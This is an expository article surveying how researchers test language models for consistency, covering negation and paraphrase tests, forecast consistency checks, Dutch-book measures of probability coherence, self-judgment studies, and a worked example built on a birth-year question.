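Older consistency tests don't use free text. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze gave models fill-in-the-blank sentences and found that they often completed "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" the same way. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues reworded such sentences and found that models often changed their answers. Both tests are easy to score because the tester only has to compare single words.

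A model that does well on negation tests may not do as well on rewording tests. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) cites a finding by Jang and Lukasiewicz that ChatGPT was more consistent under negation than other models but still likely to change its answer when someone reworded the question.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions, each in six wordings. Only a minority of the models reliably chose the same answer in all six, and high consistency often came with low accuracy. In an extreme case, a model that always picked the first option would give perfectly consistent but useless answers, as long as the options stayed in the same order.

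### Questions with linked answers

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalises these tests. It looks for inputs whose relationship guarantees a relationship between the true answers. If a model's answers don't have that relationship, at least one of them is wrong. The gap-filling method also fits this description, since two prompts about one person's birth year should get the same year.

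They applied this idea to forecasts, where nobody yet knows the right answer. For example, a model shouldn't forecast a slower men's 100-metre world record for 2040 than for 2028. The last two columns show how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
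| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for later years move only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. For Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues take the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For negation, the sum of the two probabilities has to differ from 1 by more than 0.2.

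GPT-4 does much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the first three checks. Its negation violations are almost four fifths less frequent, but in the study by Mündler and colleagues, its self-contradiction rate was only about a ninth lower than ChatGPT's. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and possibly different versions of the models. Still, if both tests measured the same general consistency, it would be odd for the improvements to differ so much.

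Fluri and colleagues also found that making a model more consistent in one way can make it less consistent in another. They instructed the models to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. GPT-4's negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise is only 5 of 104 questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo's paraphrase violations rose by 11.

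Random variation explains only a small part of the paraphrase result. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times without rewording it, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as they did with paraphrases.

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested consistency with linked facts instead of forecasts. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that answers yes to the first two questions should answer yes to the third. They saw no clear trend across OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral models, although larger models from some companies tended to do better.

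A model could get a perfect score on this test by answering yes to everything. Ward and colleagues count only the cases where a model accepts both premises, and the consistent answer to the last question is always yes. The gap-filling prompt doesn't have this problem, because it leaves the answer open.

### Probabilities and bets

Testers can also look for conflicts between a model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that Freeman was born in 1955, but only 0.4 when the question is worded differently. If the model had to trade at these prices, someone could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true from it for $0.40, then sell the ticket back for $0.60. They would make $0.20 regardless of when Freeman was born.

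A set of bets like this, which guarantees one side a loss, is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when it breaks the rules of probability.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books where a model gives one event two probabilities under different descriptions, as in the Freeman example. It also looks for cases where the model gives a narrow event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it, or where its probabilities don't add up as they should. It records only whether a Dutch book exists, not how much profit it guarantees, because doubling the bets doubles the profit.

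Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure how large the inconsistency is by limiting the total amount staked to 1. Let p_i be the model's probability for event i, and b_i the amount bet on it (negative for a bet against it). M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The largest guaranteed profit is

max_b min_j Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), where Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

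This is also the smallest distance the probabilities could move to become coherent. In the Freeman example, the bettor stakes 0.5 on each ticket and makes 0.10. Moving both probabilities by 0.10, to 0.5, would remove the conflict.

A betting test can also distinguish an inconsistent model from an uncertain one. If a model gives 1955 a probability of 0.9 after one prompt and 1960 a probability of 0.9 after another, someone could bet against both and make at least 0.40 for a total stake of 1. If the two probabilities were 0.40 and 0.38 instead, there would be no guaranteed profit. The self-contradiction rate counts one contradictory pair in each case, so the two tests should disagree about a model that is coherent but uncertain.

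Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the return falling in one of the two middle ranges. They asked each question in a fresh session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers to 95% of the questions in all five runs, so randomness was not the main cause of its inconsistency. The wording of the prompt mattered a lot, and some irrelevant notes increased the guaranteed profit tenfold. One of the largest increases came from a user's remark that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. This score, like the self-contradiction rate, therefore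 depends on both the model and how it is questioned.

The method for reading a model's probability also affects how consistent the model appears. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. They took the probabilities from the first token of the answer and also asked the model to write them down. The probabilities for the two questions should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.293 with the first-token method and 0.122 with the written one.

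The two measures also gave errors in opposite directions. Based on first-token probabilities, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs and accepted both in only 4. Based on written probabilities, it accepted both in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10. It is hard to tell from these results whether the model accepts contradictions or rejects too much.

A model that passes one probability test can still fail another. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average, though random variation alone would produce a gap of 0.013. But when exactly one of three labels had to apply, Jev's separate probabilities for them added up to 1.14 instead of 1. Part of the negation gap may come from wording, because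 two descriptions of the same event got probabilities that differed by 0.060.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model that predicts its training text perfectly can still give different answers when a prompt's wording changes. Suppose half the text comes from an author who says that Freeman was born in 1955, and half from an author who denies it. If 70% of the formal text comes from the first author and 70% of the casual text comes from the second, the model should give the 1955 claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal prompt and 0.3 after a casual one. Both probabilities are correct as predictions of the training text. But a user's writing style is not evidence of when Freeman was born, so the model is an inconsistent source for someone who wants to know his birth year.

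In this simplified case, more training text of the same kind wouldn't help. Training a model specifically to be coherent might help, but it can produce a model that is merely overconfident. Dragonevskiy found that near-zero incoherence at 7 billion parameters coincided with almost complete confidence on most items.

### Producing an answer and checking it

A model can also be inconsistent when it judges its own output. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to produce something with a certain property and then asked the same model whether the result had that property (*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*). In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers it. In another, it gives an example with a list of attributes, then checks whether the example has them all. Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line in a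 soccer stadium, such as being clearly marked, but then rejected its own list.

Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, took the 12 tests. The tests covered 491 concepts, such as heart attacks and Bayes' rule, and produced 3,951 comparisons. The score corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, so a model whose answers agree on 80% of yes-or-no questions scores 0.6. On average, the models scored 0.89 at recognising a valid example they had produced. The results were fairly stable. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 comparisons five times each, an average of 92.3% of a comparison's runs matched its most common result.

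They then measured how often each model repeated medical errors from a collection that doctors had confirmed. The analysis controlled for the models' accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions, which averaged 90%. Across 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, higher self-consistency went with more mistakes. They estimated that a self-consistency score 0.2 higher was associated with about 1.25 times the odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

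The link exists between models but not within them, so knowing which concepts a model is most consistent on doesn't help predict where it will make mistakes (p = 0.66). The evidence is therefore a comparison of only ten models. The link is also much weaker without the test of whether a model endorses an answer with an incomplete explanation. Incomplete explanations resemble a common type of mistake in the medical collection, where a model gives roughly the right advice but omits a warning or a follow-up step. A general tendency to say yes could also raise some of the consistency scores, as Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge.

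### Why a low rate doesn't prove reliability

Even if the medical result holds only for those ten models, it shows that a more consistent model isn't always safer. A warning that a model always omits produces no contradiction, just as a wrong birth year that it gives every time produces none.

Other studies find a different relationship between consistency and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar found that models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the models differed little in accuracy, and some models' training data may have included the outcomes. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) found no correlation between accuracy and consistency in older models. The relationship probably depends on the subject, the models and the kind of consistency, so testers have to check a model's answers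 against the facts to know whether it is accurate.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing

A literature search found no study that used both sentence pairs and another consistency test on the same models and facts. It is therefore untested whether a model with a low self-contradiction rate would also do well on negation, betting or role-switching tests.

Existing evidence gives little reason to assume that the sentence-pair test would agree with other consistency tests. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* compared several ways of scoring consistency and found that most didn't correlate with one another, except for three measures based on paraphrase, entailment and similarity of meaning. These three all compare what two answers mean, so a method that looks for contradictions might agree with them better than with a test of probabilities.

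Agreement between tests could also be misleading. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks that used a language model to score free-text answers tended to rank models similarly. When they separated these benchmarks from all others, sharing this scoring method predicted agreement between rankings, but sharing a subject did not. If ChatGPT judged both the sentence pairs and the answers to another test, the two tests might agree because of how ChatGPT judges. A comparison should therefore use human labels for at least one of the tests.

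### A study of one fact

A tester could start with Freeman's birth year. Every prompt identifies him as the MIT professor who works on computer vision, and none includes an earlier description that might contain mistakes. Each question goes to the model 20 times at a temperature of 1, in a new conversation each time. The results here are invented:

| Prompt | Answers |
|---|---|
| In what year was he born? | 1955: 18 times; 1960: twice |
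| What is his year of birth? | 1955: 17 times; 1960: 3 times |
| In what year was he born? Say "I don't know" if you are less than 50% sure. | 1955: 17 times; "I don't know": 3 times |
| How old did he turn in 2000? | 40: 16 times; 45: 4 times |

Two annotators who haven't seen the prompts write down the year or age in each answer. This is much less work than labelling pairs, since 80 answers form 3,160 pairs. The annotators can record a vague answer such as "the 1950s" as the whole decade, so that it doesn't conflict with 1955.

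Pairs of answers to the first prompt meet the formal definition of self-contradiction, because both answers come from the same distribution. Of these 190 pairs, 36 (19%) conflict. Between answers to the first prompt and answers to the second, 22% of pairs conflict, so rewording makes little difference. The model also keeps answering 1955 when it has the option to decline. From these three prompts, the model looks fairly confident and consistent.

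The question about his age gives a different result. Someone who turned 40 in 2000 was born in 1960, so 74% of the comparisons between this question and the first one conflict. A test that only asked for the birth year would have missed this. The tester should also ask how old a person born in 1955 turned in 2000. If the model reliably answers 45, bad arithmetic does not explain the conflict, and the model is using a different birth year when asked about his age.

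None of these answers is right, so the birth-year questions would give the model a good consistency score for a mistake.

To find out whether the tests agree in general, the tester would have to repeat this with hundreds of facts and as many models as possible. The tester would then check whether models that often contradict themselves about a birth year also give ages that don't match, and whether both tests pick out the same facts within each model. Both comparisons matter because a result can hold between models but not within them, as Mancoridis and Hitzig's medical result did.
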